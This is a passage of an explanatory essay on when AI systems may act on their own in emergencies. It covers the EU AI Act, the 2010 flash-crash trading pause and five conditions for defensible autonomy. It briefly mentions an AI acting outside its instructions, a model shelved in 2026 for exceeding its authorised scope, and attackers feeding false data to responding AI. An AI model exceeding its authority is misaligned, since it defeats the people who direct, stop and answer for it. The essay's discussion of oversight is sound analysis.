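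SAPEA reads the EU AI Act as leaving general early-warning tools off the high-risk list unless they directly affect dispatching or public benefits. The law may therefore be stricter about software that prioritises ambulances than about software that tells a whole city to evacuate. The act also exempts systems that governments use for national security, which could cover the response to a terrorist attack. SAPEA adds that many tools now in pilots lack proper documentation, and that agencies haven't consistently tested human oversight under stress.

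### From disasters to advanced AI

Disasters may be a poor guide to emergencies that AI causes, such as an automated cyberattack or a system that acts outside its instructions. Floods and fires are mostly familiar and physical, and natural processes determine how fast they develop. Engineers can estimate how long water takes to travel down a valley, and publishing an evacuation plan doesn't change the water's path.

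Speed is an argument for autonomy. If harmful software can copy itself in seconds, a ten-minute call between two agencies may be too long, however well they cooperate. Financial markets have faced a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes, and automated trading worsened the fall. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the exchange that traded a key futures contract automatically paused it for five seconds, after which its price stabilised and began to recover. No committee could have agreed on the pause in time, but people had written the rule beforehand, and it only stopped trading briefly.

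Other differences count against giving machines wide authority. An attacker can study the responding system and feed it false data. Scotti di Uccio warns that false alarms or corrupted sensor readings could make an AI system chase threats that don't exist. SAPEA points out that attackers can mislead drones with false satellite navigation signals. If the same developer built both the AI causing the emergency and the AI responding to it, the two might also share a flaw and fail for the same reason.

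Current AI systems are also least dependable in unfamiliar events. SAPEA says language models still produce plausible but false statements, and their answers tend to lack the variety needed to consider extreme cases. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A general system that could direct police, hospitals and power companies would have many more ways to exceed its authority than software that only stops a train.

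In an AI emergency, cutting off a system's network access might have to happen immediately, while finding out what it did, telling those affected and agreeing on when to restart it could take weeks and involve several companies and governments. The disaster cases are more relevant to these later stages because, as in the disasters, separate organisations would hold the information and the authority. They provide much less evidence about whether people could contain the system.

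### When autonomous action is defensible

The automatic systems with the best case so far suggest five conditions:

1. Waiting for approval would destroy most of the benefit, even if the right person already had the information.
2. People have chosen the action in advance, and a mistaken action does limited harm that they can undo.
3. Tests on real events and on ordinary days show how often the system misses a danger or raises a false alarm.
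4. People can stop the system, and a named body answers for what it does.
5. If the system loses power or data, people know at once that they have to take over.

Stopping trains before an earthquake can meet all of these conditions. Automatic sirens for a near-field tsunami come close, because an unnecessary walk uphill does most people little harm, although the old and the sick may be hurt on the way. The Oroville evacuation does not meet the first condition, because a sheriff who had the facts needed only 20 minutes to decide. Choosing which of two injured people gets the only ambulance does not meet the second, because nobody can undo that choice.

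Some people would set stricter conditions on using AI. SAPEA says morally difficult trade-offs should not be left to an AI tool, and finds no evidence yet on how much human control different crisis tasks need. The EU's chief scientific advisors, responding to SAPEA's review, said that AI tools must not replace inclusive decision-making, according to the UCP Knowledge Network. PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management* recommends a formal technical assessment of the tools' risks, which the EU has so far lacked.

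Supporters of more autonomy can object that the second condition is too strict, because delay can also do irreversible harm and waiting for certainty is itself a choice. They can also argue that requiring people to choose the action in advance rules out autonomy in unforeseen emergencies, where a system that can reason for itself might help most. SAPEA, by contrast, advises against relying on AI in unprecedented crises because there is no past data to train it on. Simulations and labelled photographs of past disasters can't settle that disagreement.
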